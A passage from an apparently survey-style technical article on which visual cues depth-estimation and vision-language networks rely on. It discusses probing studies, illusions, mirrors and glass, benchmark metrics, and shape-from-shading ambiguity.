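Neither 2019 study covers the large networks that researchers now build depth estimators on. In *DepthCues*, Danier, Aygün and colleagues (2024) tested 20 of these networks with probes. A probe is a small model trained on a network's internal activations to find out what information they contain. The network itself does not change.

Each of the six tasks tests one depth cue. For tasks about objects or regions, the researchers average the activations within each object or region, usually subtract one average from the other, and train a two-layer probe to answer a yes-or-no question. For the horizon and the vanishing point, the probe receives activations from the whole image. They try four layers of each network, keep the layer that works best on separate validation images, and repeat the training five times. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for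 four networks: two depth estimators, DINOv2 (trained on unlabelled images) and CLIP (trained on captions).

| Cue | Task for the probe | Depth Anything V2 | DINOv2 | MiDaS | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height in the picture | Find the horizon | 83.7 | 79.1 | 71.0 | 27.6 |
| Light and shadow | Does this shadow belong to this object? | 84.7 | 84.0 | 77.7 | 62.5 |
| Occlusion | Does something cover part of this object? | 81.0 | 79.9 | 74.0 | 58.4 |
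| Perspective | Find the main vanishing point | 96.9 | 94.5 | 84.9 | 58.4 |
| Size | Is this object larger than that one in reality? | 83.5 | 83.6 | 77.7 | 68.4 |
| Texture gradient | Is this patch of a surface nearer than that one? | 90.0 | 80.3 | 83.8 | 66.7 |

Guessing gives about 50% on the four yes-or-no tasks. The researchers themselves answered 95% of a random sample correctly across all six.

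Depth Anything V2 had the best average score and CLIP the worst. Training on depth was not essential, since several networks without it beat MiDaS, which had it, and one of them, DINOv2, came second overall. The ranking was different for texture gradient, where CroCo did best at 92.4%. CroCo learns to fill in missing parts of a scene with the help of a second viewpoint, and was among the weaker networks at finding the horizon, at 56.6%. Danier and colleagues suggest that comparing viewpoints teaches a network about fine surface detail, but texture gradient was also the only task with rendered images.

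Networks that scored well on the cues also tended to estimate depth well, but their scores were only weakly related to how well they classified objects. This makes it less likely that the cue scores just measure general quality. The networks still may not derive depth from the cues, because a network that represents depth well for some other reason could also score well on them.

To test for a causal link, Danier and colleagues fine-tuned DINOv2 and CLIP on the six tasks, then tested depth estimation with a linear probe. On NYU, the fine-tuned activations alone gave slightly worse results than the original activations. Joining the two sets raised δ1 from 87.8% to 88.5% for DINOv2 and from 43.8% to 44.3% for CLIP. On a second dataset, in which people had marked the nearer of two points, the rate of disagreement with their judgments fell from 35.3% to 33.5% for CLIP and from 12.0% to 11.7%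 for DINOv2.

Adding random noise instead of the fine-tuned activations didn't improve depth estimates, so the larger input alone doesn't explain the gains. A stricter control would add activations fine-tuned on something unrelated to depth. Even if the gains do come from better knowledge of cues, they are small and only weakly support the idea that such knowledge improves depth estimates.

### Information that a network contains but doesn't use

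A probe can succeed where the network fails because the researcher trains the probe to extract the information, while the network's later layers have learned something else and may not use it. In MonoDepth, for example, a probe might recover the exact height of the horizon from an early layer, which still contains most of the information in the image, even though the depth map reflects only 60% of a shift in the horizon.

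Results also depend on the type of probe. When Danier and colleagues replaced their two-layer probes with linear ones, which can only add up weighted activations, performance on the shadow task dropped almost to chance. In *When Depth Is Better Told Than Shown* (2026), a linear probe's depth error grew twelvefold between the first and the 35th layer of Qwen3-VL, a model that answers questions about pictures in words. A non-linear probe on the 35th layer brought the error back to its first-layer level, so the depth information was still there, but in a form that a linear probe couldn't recover.

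Finding out what a network uses requires intervention. A researcher can change a cue in the picture, as van Dijk and de Croon did, and check whether the output changes accordingly. A researcher can also leave the picture alone, change the internal activations that carry the information, and do the same check.

Zou and Marttinen (2026), in *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models*, asked eleven vision-language models which of two objects was closer to the camera. In their rendered scenes, depth, apparent size and height in the picture varied independently, so objects did not have to rest on the floor. When the closer object was also larger and lower in the picture, Qwen3-VL-8B was right 94.4% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 50.2% when the closer object was smaller and to 42.8% when it was higher. LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B's accuracy fell to 7.4% when the closer object was higher,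 which means it almost always chose the farther one.

A linear probe on Qwen3-VL-8B's activations nevertheless predicted the correct depth order in 99.0% of the scenes with misleading height. Zou and Marttinen trained the probe on scenes in which neither size nor height predicted depth. Its accuracy fell to 63% when they replaced the picture with a grey one, so its depth predictions depended on the image and not on the objects' names.

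They then strengthened this information inside the model. Let c₁ and c₂ be the average activations for the two objects, and u the direction in which the probe reads depth. The sign of

z = u · (c₁ − c₂)

indicates which object the activations represent as closer. The intervention adds a multiple of u to the activations of that object and subtracts it from those of the other. It doesn't use the correct answer, so if the activations have the order wrong, it strengthens the error.

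| Qwen3-VL-8B, correct answers | Rendered, size misleads | Rendered, height misleads | Photographs, size misleads | Photographs, height misleads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 50.2% | 42.8% | 77.5% | 75.0% |
| Told not to rely on the cues | 45.6% | 36.0% | 74.2% | 68.8% |
| Random direction added | 51.6% | 41.5% | 75.5% | 73.7% |
| Depth direction strengthened | 90.8% | 71.4% | 78.9% | 80.6% |

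The results for random directions show that a large disturbance alone would not have helped. The model can evidently use its depth information when that information is strong enough. Before the intervention, its answers on rendered scenes hardly varied with z, so it mostly wasn't using the information there. Its answers on photographs already followed z fairly well, so the intervention had less to correct.

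Results for other models were less clear. Strengthening the depth direction in Gemma-4-12B raised its score by 8.6 points on rendered scenes with misleading size cues but lowered it by 7.7 points on the corresponding photographs, even though a probe could read depth from its activations too. Zou and Marttinen conclude that information a probe can read doesn't always give equal control over the model's answer.

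The 99.0% result matters most for the three explanations. If a network contains the correct depth order but gives the wrong answer, the picture was not ambiguous. The network instead follows a cue that is useful in ordinary photographs. Among the indoor object pairs that Zou and Marttinen examined, the clearly lower object was closer in 76.3% of cases, and the clearly larger one in 58.1%. The shortcut explanation predicts that networks will follow such cues, and height, the more reliable of the two, was also the stronger influence in eight of the eleven models.

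### What is known about newer models

Apparently nobody has published a repeat of the pasted-car experiments on a depth network from 2025 or 2026, so the finding that position outweighs size is untested on current systems. A different result is plausible because newer networks learn from many cameras, with no fixed link between image row and distance across their training pictures, and because many of them are transformers rather than convolutional networks. But leading models still made about twice as many errors with strongly rolled cameras in the SpatialArena comparison, so they still depend on how the camera is held.

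*Disentangling Pictorial Cue Understanding from Language Bias in VLMs* (2026) is the closest test of a recent depth network. It uses pictures that contain only one or a few cues and includes Depth Anything V2 as a baseline. Height in the picture and relative size were the most useful cues for ordering objects by depth, and Depth Anything V2 did better when more cues were present. Because the cues appeared alone or in combination, the test shows which cues a network can use, but not which cue it follows when they conflict. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) filtered pictures to suppress one kind of cue at a time. It examined features inside DINOv2 rather than a finished depth map, and found that some depth-related features responded mainly to perspective, others to shadows, and others to changes in texture.

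*Self-Supervised Perceptually Interpretable Monocular Depth Estimation* (2026) proposes a network that separates the picture into components, estimates inverse depth from each in its own branch, and combines the results. Researchers can then subtract a branch to measure its influence. This makes the new network easier to inspect but doesn't show which cues existing networks use.

In their 2019 experiment, van Dijk and de Croon compared ratios of estimated distances, which mean little if a network's output has an unknown offset. To repeat the experiment with such a network, researchers would have to use a version that outputs metres, or first align each depth map using the parts of the road that the pasted car doesn't touch.

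For models that answer in words, the evidence is recent and fairly consistent. In *Why Far Looks Up*, Min, Jung and colleagues (2026) sorted the questions in two existing tests by whether the farther object was higher in the picture. In EmbSpatial-Bench, the farther object was higher in 80.9% of the depth questions and clearly lower in only 10.7%. Qwen3-VL-235B, a much larger relative of the model above, answered 73.3% of the questions correctly when the farther object was higher, but 41.7% when it was clearly lower. The overall score mostly hides this gap because so few questions are of the second kind.

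Photographs could differ in ways other than the objects' height in the picture, so Min and colleagues also rendered a tunnel with objects on its floor, walls and ceiling. Moving an object around the tunnel wall changes its height in the picture but not its depth. Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 0.776 when the farther object was higher and 0.360 when it was lower, where chance is 0.5.

They also trained three smaller models on up to two million additional spatial examples. NVILA-Lite-2B's gap between the two kinds of question fell from 34 percentage points to 3 on CV-Bench, but only from 22 to 20 on EmbSpatial-Bench, where Qwen2.5-VL-3B's gap grew from 22 to 37. Explaining the gap by training data would therefore require identifying which examples made the difference, but the experiment varied the amount of data without varying how often height and distance disagreed in it.

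## Flat pictures, mirrors and glass

A mural painted in perspective contains most of the depth cues of the scene it shows. The painted street narrows towards a vanishing point and the painted cars shrink with distance, but the whole picture lies on a flat wall. A photograph that shows only the mural could equally be of a real street or a flat painting. Including the edge of the wall helps to distinguish them, and a second photograph from another position usually shows which it is. Researchers can therefore add either one and check whether a network's error disappears.

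A stereo camera provides the second photograph. It has two lenses side by side, and a point in the scene appears farther to the left in the right-hand picture. This shift is the disparity,

d = fB / Z

where f is the focal length in pixels, B the distance between the lenses and Z the depth. With f = 700 and lenses 6 centimetres apart, a wall 2 metres away shifts by 21 pixels, and so does every car painted on it. A real car 20 metres away would shift by only 2.

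### Five kinds of illusion

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected nearly 3,000 scenes for *3D Visual Illusion Depth Estimation* to measure how often such pictures mislead networks. The scenes cover five kinds of illusion: paintings on walls and floors, pictures on paper, videos playing on screens, holograms, and mirrors. The training set has 178,912 frames. Most come from web videos, but videos of mirrors were hard to find, so the group used video generators such as Sora to produce 2,382 mirror frames.

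The web videos had no measured depth, so Yao and colleagues ran Depth Anything V2 on each frame. Its output was completely wrong inside the illusions. To correct it, they marked each illusion and a neighbouring region of the same surface, fitted a plane to the network's disparities in that region, and extended the plane across the illusion.

This works without knowing the camera's settings. A plane in space satisfies aX + bY + cZ + e = 0. Dividing by Z, and using X/Z = u/f, Y/Z = v/f and 1/Z = d/(fB), gives

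au + bv + (e/B)d + cf = 0

where u and v are the pixel's coordinates measured from the centre of the picture. Disparity on a flat surface therefore changes at a constant rate across the picture. If the wall has a disparity of 20 pixels on the left of a poster and 24 on the right, the middle of the poster must have 22, whatever the poster shows. To keep stray pixels from tilting the plane, the program repeatedly draws three points at random, computes the plane through them, and keeps the plane that agrees with the most other points.

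The accuracy of the labels depends on Depth Anything V2's output for the surroundings and on the surface really being flat. The test set avoids both problems because the group recorded it with a stereo camera and a laser depth camera fixed together. It has 617 frames from 72 real scenes, but it contains only paintings, printed pictures and screens, so its results don't cover mirrors or holograms.

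### What a second view changes

The main score is the share of pixels whose disparity is off by more than 2 pixels. RAFT-Stereo is a network that matches each pixel of the left picture with pixels in the same row of the right one. VGGT and DUSt3R are more general and can estimate the geometry from several pictures taken from unknown positions.

| System | Input | Disparity off by more than 2 pixels | AbsRel | δ1 |
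|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth Anything V2 | One picture | 61% | 0.14 | 92.9% |
| Marigold | One picture | 66% | 0.45 | 63.7% |
| Depth Pro, aligned to the true depth | One picture | 45% | 0.09 | 93.8% |
| DUSt3R | Several pictures | 53% | 0.25 | 87.1% |
| VGGT | Several pictures | 53% | 0.13 | 78.5% |
| RAFT-Stereo | Stereo pair | 24% | 0.04 | 99.2% |

The first score is strict because, for the camera in the example above, 2 pixels correspond to only about 5 centimetres on a wall 1 metre away. Depth Anything V2 exceeds this limit on most pixels but stays within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth on 93% of pixels, so it more often predicts a bend in a flat surface than a deep hole.

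RAFT-Stereo's result fits the ambiguity account better than VGGT's does. Yao and colleagues describe VGGT as a multi-view method, which implies that it received both pictures. If so, it had the information that RAFT-Stereo used and still did much worse. They conclude that VGGT and DUSt3R rely on what single pictures usually look like, even when matching the pictures contradicts it. If they are right, the error comes from a learned preference, which is closer to a shortcut than to ambiguity.

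The 53% figure overstates the effect of the illusion, however. Yao and colleagues found that on ordinary opaque surfaces in another collection, Booster, VGGT missed the same mark on 32% of pixels and RAFT-Stereo on 13%. So VGGT was about two and a half times as likely to miss it even without an illusion. Part of the reason may be that RAFT-Stereo works on a pair of images whose rows are already aligned, whereas VGGT also has to estimate the camera positions. The two collections differ in resolution, so subtracting one collection's figure from the other's would not isolate the effect of the illusion. That would require photographing the same walls with and without the pictures.

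The explanation for VGGT's failure also depends on whether it had trained on illusions. Yao and colleagues write in their main text that they fine-tuned "the models" on their dataset before testing, which could include the competitors, but in their appendix they mention only one model. Nguyen, Xu and Huang (2025), in *The 3D Mirage*, reprint the results and mark every competitor as not fine-tuned. This is more likely, since Depth Anything V2 should have scored higher than 61% if it had trained on 178,912 corrected frames. If the competitors were not fine-tuned, VGGT may have failed because it had seen too few murals. That explanation would be weak if VGGT had trained on all those frames.

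Yao and colleagues fine-tuned their own system, which combines a stereo network with Depth Anything V2. A vision-language model looks for glass and mirrors and helps decide which of the two to use in each region. On flat pictures, the full system was wrong on 27% of pixels, slightly more than RAFT-Stereo alone.

### Street art with and without its surroundings

Wider context can also reveal that a painting is flat. Nguyen and colleagues show a road with an illusion painted on it. Depth Anything V2 predicts a flat road when given the whole scene, but predicts obstacles when given only the painted part. Barrow and Tenenbaum describe the same situation with a wall seen through a tube.

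Their collection, 3D-Mirage, has 468 photographs of pavement art, murals and large advertisements. About 80% were taken outdoors, and 16% show an illusion that spans several surfaces, such as a wall and the floor below it. The group outlined every illusion by hand and cut out any real people or objects standing on it. They then made four random crops of each photograph, with the illusion filling at least 40% of each crop. This gives 1,872 pairs of full picture and crop.

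There is no measured depth. The score relies on the fact that the surfaces are flat or gently curved, so that any sharp bend in the depth map must be false. It takes four steps:

1. Run the network on the full picture and on the crop, then cut the matching area out of the first depth map and enlarge it to the size of the second.
2. Rescale the depths inside the illusion so that nearly all of them lie between 0 and 1.
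3. At each pixel, compute the second difference, which along a row is z(i − 1) − 2z(i) + z(i + 1). It is zero wherever depth changes at a constant rate.
4. Add up the largest tenth of these values, ignoring their signs.

Each pair gives a vector of two numbers, t = (t_full, t_crop). The final score is the length of the average t plus the average length of t. For the large version of Depth Anything V2, these terms are 488.8 and 505.8, which total 994.6.

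| Network | Curvature score |
|---|---|
| Depth Anything, large | 495 |
| ZoeDepth | 589 |
| Depth Pro | 649 |
| MiDaS | 670 |
| Depth Anything V2, large | 995 |
| Marigold | 1,427 |
| DepthFM | 2,083 |
| Depth Anything V2, large, after adaptation | 59 |

The bends were generally stronger in the crops, as the ambiguity account predicts. Resizing may contribute to the difference, because enlarging part of a depth map smooths it, and only the maps from the full pictures are enlarged this way. The full pictures also scored high, so the surroundings reduced the error without removing it.

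### Does the score punish sharp depth maps?

Depth Anything V2 does twice as badly on this score as the network it replaced, although its depth maps are better in most other respects. The score may be worse partly because the maps are sharper. Suppose two networks both turn a painted line into a false step of height 1. The first puts the whole step between two neighbouring pixels (0, 0, 1, 1), and the second spreads it over four equal increments (0, 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1, 1). The absolute second differences add up to 2 for the first network and 0.5 for the second. The false steps are equally high, but the sharper one scores four times as much.

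Nguyen and colleagues' own comparisons support this. The medium-sized versions of the two networks gave similar results on easy photographs, but on hard ones Depth Anything V2 drew the false structure with sharper edges. The researchers attribute its higher score mainly to these sharper edges. However, a large version of Depth Anything V2 for outdoor scenes improved its score partly by filling illusions with smooth, featureless patches that did not follow the real surface.

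Sharpness alone does not produce a high score, though. For four of the scenes, the group used an image editor to replace the illusion with plain texture, keeping the surroundings as similar as possible. The score was 861 with the illusion and 54 without it, and adding noise to the edited pictures raised it to 65 at most. So a high score indicates that an illusion misled the network, but the difference between 495 and 995 doesn't show that Depth Anything V2 is misled more often than its predecessor, or into larger errors.

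Two other features of the score limit comparisons between networks. The rescaling in the second step removes the size of the error, so a false bump of 2 centimetres on a wall that faces the camera can count as much as a false pit of 2 metres. By the plane equation above, a flat road has zero second differences only in inverse depth. If a network outputs depth, even a correct road therefore measures as slightly curved unless the evaluator converts the output first.

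### Teaching a network to keep paintings flat

To reduce these errors, Nguyen and colleagues trained a copy of Depth Anything V2 while keeping the original as a "teacher". They added about 4 million adjustable weights to the copy, roughly 1% of its size, and froze the rest. Inside an illusion, the loss penalises second differences and pulls the depth towards planes fitted to the teacher's output in a narrow ring around the illusion. Outside, it penalises any departure from the teacher's output. They trained the copy on 421 of the photographs, mixed with ordinary street scenes, and tested it on the remaining 47.

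The fall from 995 to 59 is less impressive than it looks, because the training loss penalises almost the same quantity the score measures. The next table shows how much ordinary accuracy drops. Its first row is for a network trained without the flattening part of the loss, used as a substitute for the original network.

| Version | Curvature score | Nearer point correct | AbsRel, rooms (NYU) | AbsRel, streets (KITTI) |
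|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the flattening part | 989 | 97.1% | 0.162 | 0.341 |
| Without the part that preserves the background | 43 | 94.0% | 0.153 | 0.351 |
| Both parts | 59 | 96.1% | 0.160 | 0.342 |

This lowers accuracy by about one percentage point on the two-point test and barely worsens results on the other two. (The errors on rooms are more than three times what Yang and colleagues reported for Depth Anything V2, presumably because of a different alignment, so only the differences between rows are informative.) A cruder method, which retrained the whole encoder, achieved a curvature score of 28, but the resulting network picked the nearer of two points only 58.5% of the time, little better than chance. The curvature score alone therefore doesn't show whether a network recognises paintings or has stopped estimating depth.

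Yao and colleagues' real test scenes are a better check because their depth was measured and the adapted network had not trained on them. The adapted network's error exceeded 2 pixels on 27% of pixels, compared with the 61% that Yao and colleagues reported for the original. That would put it close to RAFT-Stereo, even though it works from only one picture. The comparison is shaky because the two groups seem to have measured differently. For Marigold without adaptation, Yao and colleagues report a δ1 of 63.7%, and Nguyen and colleagues 83.7%. Where Nguyen and colleagues measured both versions themselves, the gains were smaller. ZoeDepth's δ1 rose from 76.2% to 84.8%, and Marigold's from 83.7% to 84.9%.

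If the improvement is real, it counts against ambiguity as the main cause of these errors, because the adapted network receives no more information about the scene than the original did. It supports the data account, since a few hundred corrected photographs were enough. However, every marked region in 3D-Mirage is a painting, so a network could do well by flattening anything that resembles street art. Such a network might also flatten real pits, because a good painting of a pit looks just like a pit from the right position. The decisive test would pair painted pits with real ones, and Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested potholes, kerbs or speed bumps. If the adapted network also judged real holes to be flat, it would have only replaced one guess about an ambiguous picture with another.

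### What is the depth of a mirror?

Everyone agrees on the correct depth for a mural, but for a mirror it could be either the distance to the glass, which is hardly visible when clean, or the distance at which the reflection appears.

Suppose a mirror hangs 2 metres from a stereo camera, and a chair stands 1 metre in front of the mirror. Light from the chair travels 1 metre to the glass and 2 metres back to the camera, so the reflected chair appears 3 metres away. With the earlier focal length and lens spacing, its disparity is 14 pixels, while a mark on the glass would have a disparity of 21. A stereo network that matches the chair correctly returns 3 metres, and adding more pictures doesn't change the result. A second viewpoint reveals that a mural is flat, but it makes the room behind a mirror look more real. Locating the glass requires other evidence, such as the frame, a smudge, or the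 same chair appearing outside the mirror.

A window raises the same problem, except that the second surface really exists. According to *SeeGroup* (2026), it is common to treat glass as opaque and label its front, while another line of work deliberately ignores the glass and labels what lies behind it. The choice determines what counts as an error. The table gives the relative error for a window 2 metres away with a garden wall at 10 metres.

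| Network's answer | Error if the label is the glass | Error if the label is the garden wall |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 0 | 0.8 |
| 10 m | 4.0 | 0 |
| 6 m | 2.0 | 0.4 |

Without a stated convention, neither 2 metres nor 10 metres is a mistake. An answer of 6 metres is wrong under either convention, because nothing is there. But a network trained with a squared error on both kinds of label will tend towards such a compromise, as does a network that cannot tell a room from a dollhouse.

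Whether a depth map should record the glass or what lies behind it can depend on the map's purpose. Booster, the collection with the opaque surfaces mentioned earlier, labels only the nearest surface. Zama Ramirez, Costanzino and colleagues (2023) justify this on the grounds that cars and robots must not run into the glass. A program that inserts furniture into a photograph of a shop window might need the depth of the background instead.

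### Glass and mirrors in Booster

Zama Ramirez, Tosi and colleagues (2022) introduced the Booster dataset in *Open Challenges in Deep Stereo* because they regarded shiny and transparent surfaces as the main cause of failure in stereo networks. Ordinary sensors cannot measure such surfaces reliably, so the group first photographed each scene as it was, then covered the glass and mirrors with paint or spray. They projected random coloured patterns onto everything from six projectors and took about a hundred more pictures. A stereo network can match the painted surfaces easily, and its averaged result became the label for the original photographs. The 2023 version has 606 stereo pairs from 85 indoor scenes.

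Zama Ramirez and colleagues also sorted materials by how closely the things reflected in them or visible through them resemble real objects. The table shows how often CREStereo, the best stereo network in their comparison, was off by more than 2 pixels at a quarter of the full resolution, before and after they fine-tuned it on other Booster scenes.

| Material | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Matte and opaque | 3.5% | 4.9% |
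| Frosted glass, rough metal, glossy tiles | 12.9% | 6.0% |
| Coloured or textured glass, uneven shiny surfaces | 28.9% | 15.7% |
| Mirrors and clear glass | 56.3% | 32.9% |

The error rises steadily from row to row, which fits the optics, because the network more readily matches a reflection as a real object the more it looks like one. Fine-tuning on only 228 Booster images and an older stereo collection cut the error on mirrors and clear glass by about 40%, so part of the error came from a lack of training examples. The remaining 33% is still nearly seven times the error on matte surfaces. More examples might reduce it further, but matching alone cannot locate the surface of a clean mirror.

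Zama Ramirez and colleagues suggest that a network that relies on the layout of a room should have an advantage here, and they show a mirror on which a single-image network did better than a stereo network. Yao and colleagues' figures for Booster give limited support to this. Their "transparent" regions probably include mirrors, because Booster's material classes do not separate mirrors from transparent surfaces.

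| System | Off by more than 2 pixels, other regions | Off by more than 2 pixels, transparent regions |
|---|---|---|
| RAFT-Stereo | 13% | 68% |
| VGGT | 32% | 72% |
| Depth Anything V2 | 47% | 78% |
| Depth Pro, aligned to the true depth | 53% | 64% |
| Yao and colleagues' combined system | 10% | 57% |

Transparency multiplies RAFT-Stereo's error by five but raises Depth Pro's by only about a fifth, leaving Depth Pro slightly more accurate on transparent regions. Depth Anything V2 is less accurate than RAFT-Stereo whether or not the region is transparent. The error of single-image networks grows by a smaller factor on glass largely because they are less precise to begin with. The combined system does best on transparent regions, which suggests that matching and context fail in partly different places.

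### Seeing the glass or learning the convention

A network that does better on glass after fine-tuning may have learned to detect the glass, or only which of two surfaces the evaluators want. *Seeing and Seeing Through the Glass* (Wen, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) tested ten single-image networks on photographs of glass, plastic, liquids and ice, scoring only the frontmost surface. The researchers could not measure the distances accurately, so they marked which points were nearer. Depth Pro ordered 87% of pairs correctly, and Depth Anything V2 85%. On the harder task of ordering four points, Metric3D V2 was correct for 55% of sets, and for 75% after fine-tuning on rendered scenes with front-surface labels.

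Either explanation could produce this gain. Testing a network that outputs every visible surface would distinguish between them, because such a network doesn't have to choose one surface. Wen and colleagues count a new layer each time the line of sight passes from one material into another. For a window, the front of the pane is layer 1, its back is layer 2, and the wall behind it is layer 3. They left reflections out of their labels, so a chair seen in a mirror is not a layer, and there is still no convention for mirrors.

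Such a network must also detect when there is only one surface. Xu and Huang (2026), in *Depth Any Seen*, compared two designs that can each output up to four depths per pixel. The simpler one always outputs four. In a test on real photographs, it gave a background for every transparent point, but also for 98.5% of the opaque ones. The other design gives each depth a probability that the surface exists, and training lowers this probability when the depth matches no surface. It gave a background for 81.5% of the transparent points and only 19.2% of the opaque ones. A network can therefore usually determine from one picture whether a point lies on a transparent surface. When an ordinary depth network returns the garden instead of the window, the picture may well contain enough information to find both.

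### What people see

None of these collections includes a measurement of human vision. Yao and colleagues write that the illusions make flat things look three-dimensional to people, and during labelling they deleted frames in which people could not perceive the illusion. This selection doesn't show how much depth the annotators saw in the remaining frames or whether they mistook it for real depth. Nguyen and colleagues report no test with human observers either. Wen and colleagues state that people naturally perceive both a transparent surface and the objects behind it. They did all the labelling themselves because they judged the idea of several depths at one point too unfamiliar for paid annotators.

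The labelling does show that people can recognise the illusions in these photographs. Annotators had to tell a painted pit from the real pedestrian standing on it before they could outline the pit or cut out the pedestrian. People can evidently see depth in a painting while knowing that the wall is flat, whereas a depth map can record only one of the two. But the annotators were looking for illusions and had as much time as they needed, so their success doesn't show what a passer-by would see at a glance.

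An experiment would have to ask separately how deep the painted pit looks and whether it is safe to step there, because the same observer might answer "2 metres" to the first question and "yes" to the second. Only the second answer is comparable with the labels in these collections. The observers should also see the same crops as the networks, since seeing the whole pavement would give them information that the networks lack.

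## Surface orientation and shading

A network could estimate surface normals from shading, or it could ignore the shading and recognise that a ball is round or that a floor is horizontal. Unusual light should mislead a network that relies on shading, while an unfamiliar object should mislead one that relies on recognition.

### Angular error

The angular error between a predicted normal n̂ and the true normal n is

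error = arccos(n̂ · n)

If the true normal is (0.6, 0, −0.8) and the network predicts (0.8, 0, −0.6), the dot product is 0.96 and the error is 16.3 degrees. Good current networks have average errors of about this size. By comparison, a network that predicted that every visible point of a ball faces the camera would be off by 45 degrees on average.

Tiny depth errors can cause large errors in surface orientation. The earlier camera has a focal length of 700 pixels, so neighbouring pixels show points 2.9 millimetres apart on a wall 2 metres away. If the estimated depth rises by 1 millimetre from one pixel to the next, the estimated surface has a slope of 0.35 and its normal is off by 19 degrees, although the depth error is only 0.05%. A good depth score is therefore weak evidence that a network estimates orientation correctly.

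### Does the light matter?

Changing only the light can show whether a network relies on shading. *From Images to 3D Shape Attributes* (2016) ran this test on a network that estimates properties such as how planar an object is. It used 100 lighting set-ups, each with one to six coloured lamps in random positions. Under any one set-up, the predicted and true shapes had an average rank correlation of 0.9. For clear-cut objects such as cubes and spheres, the network's scores varied across set-ups with a standard deviation of only 0.06 to 0.08, while the average scores for cubes and spheres differed by 0.7. The network occasionally failed when harsh light hid details.

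This stability is equally consistent with a network that relies on the outline, which was a better guide to shape than shading in Barron and Malik's tests, and with one that uses shading and correctly accounts for the lighting. A more informative test would use pictures in which the outline doesn't help, or a network that cannot recognise objects.

### Bumps and dents

Shading alone does not distinguish a bump from a dent, as the grey disc showed. If the upper slope of a bump has the normal (0, 0.6, −0.8) and the lower slope has the normal (0, −0.6, −0.8), a dent of the same shape has these two normals swapped.

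| Shape | Direction of the lamp | Cosine, upper slope | Cosine, lower slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bump | Above (0, 0.6, −0.8) | 1.00 | 0.28 |
| Dent | Below (0, −0.6, −0.8) | 1.00 | 0.28 |
| Dent | Above (0, 0.6, −0.8) | 0.28 | 1.00 |

The first two rows give the same image because the horizontal and vertical components of both the surface normal and the lamp direction change sign together. This is the bas-relief ambiguity with λ = −1.

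Mistaking a bump for a dent, or the reverse, turns each normal by twice its slant, which is 74 degrees on these slopes and 90 degrees on average over a half-ball. Predicting a flat surface for the half-ball gives an average error of only 45 degrees. If bumps and dents are equally likely, a network trained on squared error will tend towards their average, as with the room and the dollhouse, and here the average is a flat surface facing the camera.

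When shading fits both a bump and a hollow, people rarely see a flat surface in between. They assume that light comes from above, and *Effects of Specular Highlights on Perceived Surface Convexity* reports that the assumed direction is centred almost directly overhead. But in one experiment in *Directional Bias in the Perception of Cast Shadows*, a preference for seeing bumps completely overrode this assumption. A network could learn either bias from its training images.

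### A network that returns several shapes

*Multistable Shape from Shading Emerges from Patch Diffusion* (Han, Zickler and Nishino, 2024) presents a model that can return both the bump and the dent. It works on grey patches of 16 by 16 pixels, which are too small to show what the object is.

The training patches come from about 8,000 rendered images of 400 everyday objects. All are matte, without cast shadows, and lit from random directions within 60 degrees of the line of sight. A program adds noise to the true normals x₀ of each patch:

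x_t = √α_t · x₀ + √(1 − α_t) · ω

Here ω is random noise, and α_t falls from near 1 towards 0 as the step number t grows, so the normals gradually disappear. The network receives the noisy normals and the patch's brightness, and learns to estimate ω. For a new patch, it starts from pure noise and removes the estimated noise over 50 steps. Different starting noise can produce different shapes that fit the same brightness.

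Left to themselves, neighbouring patches would often disagree, one showing a bump and the next a dent. The program makes them agree in three ways:

1. During the denoising, it adjusts the normals to reduce two penalties. One applies when the slopes cannot belong to a single continuous surface, which requires ∂p/∂y = ∂q/∂x. The other applies when curvature changes abruptly at the seam between patches.
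2. It repeats the process at lower resolutions and then returns to the full one, so that distant parts of the picture can influence each other.
3. For each patch, it calculates the lamp direction that best explains the brightness. It sorts these directions into two groups and reverses the patches in the smaller group, turning bumps into dents or the other way round.

In a picture of four separate bumps, each could independently be a bump or a dent, which gives 16 possible scenes. The lighting step reduces these to two by requiring a common lamp. It doesn't favour light from above or from below.

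Han and colleagues also added a reversed copy of each training patch that showed no background, so that the model trained equally on bumps and dents in those patches. They tested versions of the model trained with and without these copies on photographs of seven matte objects, such as a cat and a turtle, each lit by a single distant lamp. The table gives median angular errors averaged over the seven objects. Wonder3D is a much larger network, built on an image generator and trained on more than 30,000 objects.

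| Method | Average of the median errors |
|---|---|
| Patch model, without reversed copies | 13.5° |
| Wonder3D | 15.7° |
| Patch model, with reversed copies | 16.3° |
| Older shading program, given the true light direction | 17.3° |
| Barron and Malik's program | 19.3° |

The scores for the patch model and Wonder3D overstate their typical accuracy, because each is the average of the best five of 50 attempts. But both models had this advantage, and the patch model still matched the much larger Wonder3D, even though it cannot recognise an object such as a turtle. For plain matte objects under one lamp, shading and fragments of outline are evidently enough to reach this accuracy. Large networks may still use other information.

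The reversed copies made the model less accurate on these photographs. Most everyday objects bulge outwards, so a preference for bumps is usually right.

### Which shape other networks choose

Han and colleagues made the ambiguous pictures by rendering surfaces that people can see as either raised or sunken: four circles, nested rings, a star and a snake. They sampled 100 shapes from each model and measured how far these were from an ideal set in which half the shapes are raised and half are sunken, so lower numbers are better.

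| Picture | Wonder3D | Patch model, without reversed copies | Patch model, with reversed copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four circles | 30.9 | 33.8 | 12.6 |
| Nested rings | 39.0 | 39.6 | 30.0 |
| Star | 27.8 | 22.0 | 17.3 |
| Snake | 27.9 | 23.0 | 18.3 |

When trained with the reversed copies, the patch model returned both shapes for every picture, while Wonder3D returned only one shape or a nearly flat surface. Without the copies, the patch model did slightly worse than Wonder3D on the two round patterns. Han and colleagues suspect that this is because the training set contains many rounded, bulging objects. The paper's title describes the double answers as emerging from the method, but for round shapes they depend heavily on training with the reversed copies.

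Of the other networks, Wonder3D and Marigold tended to return the shape that fits light from above, while Depth Anything returned bumps for some of the same pictures. For an image of cobbles lit from below, Depth Anything correctly returned bumps, but Wonder3D, Marigold, and Barron and Malik's program returned dents. Han and colleagues also used two satellite photographs of Martian craters, which people often mistake for hills. The patch model gave both interpretations, and each of the three other networks tested gave only one.

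With so few pictures, Depth Anything's outputs may not reflect a general preference for bumps. Turning each picture upside down would be a better test, because it should change the output of a network biased toward light from above but not the output of one biased toward bumps.

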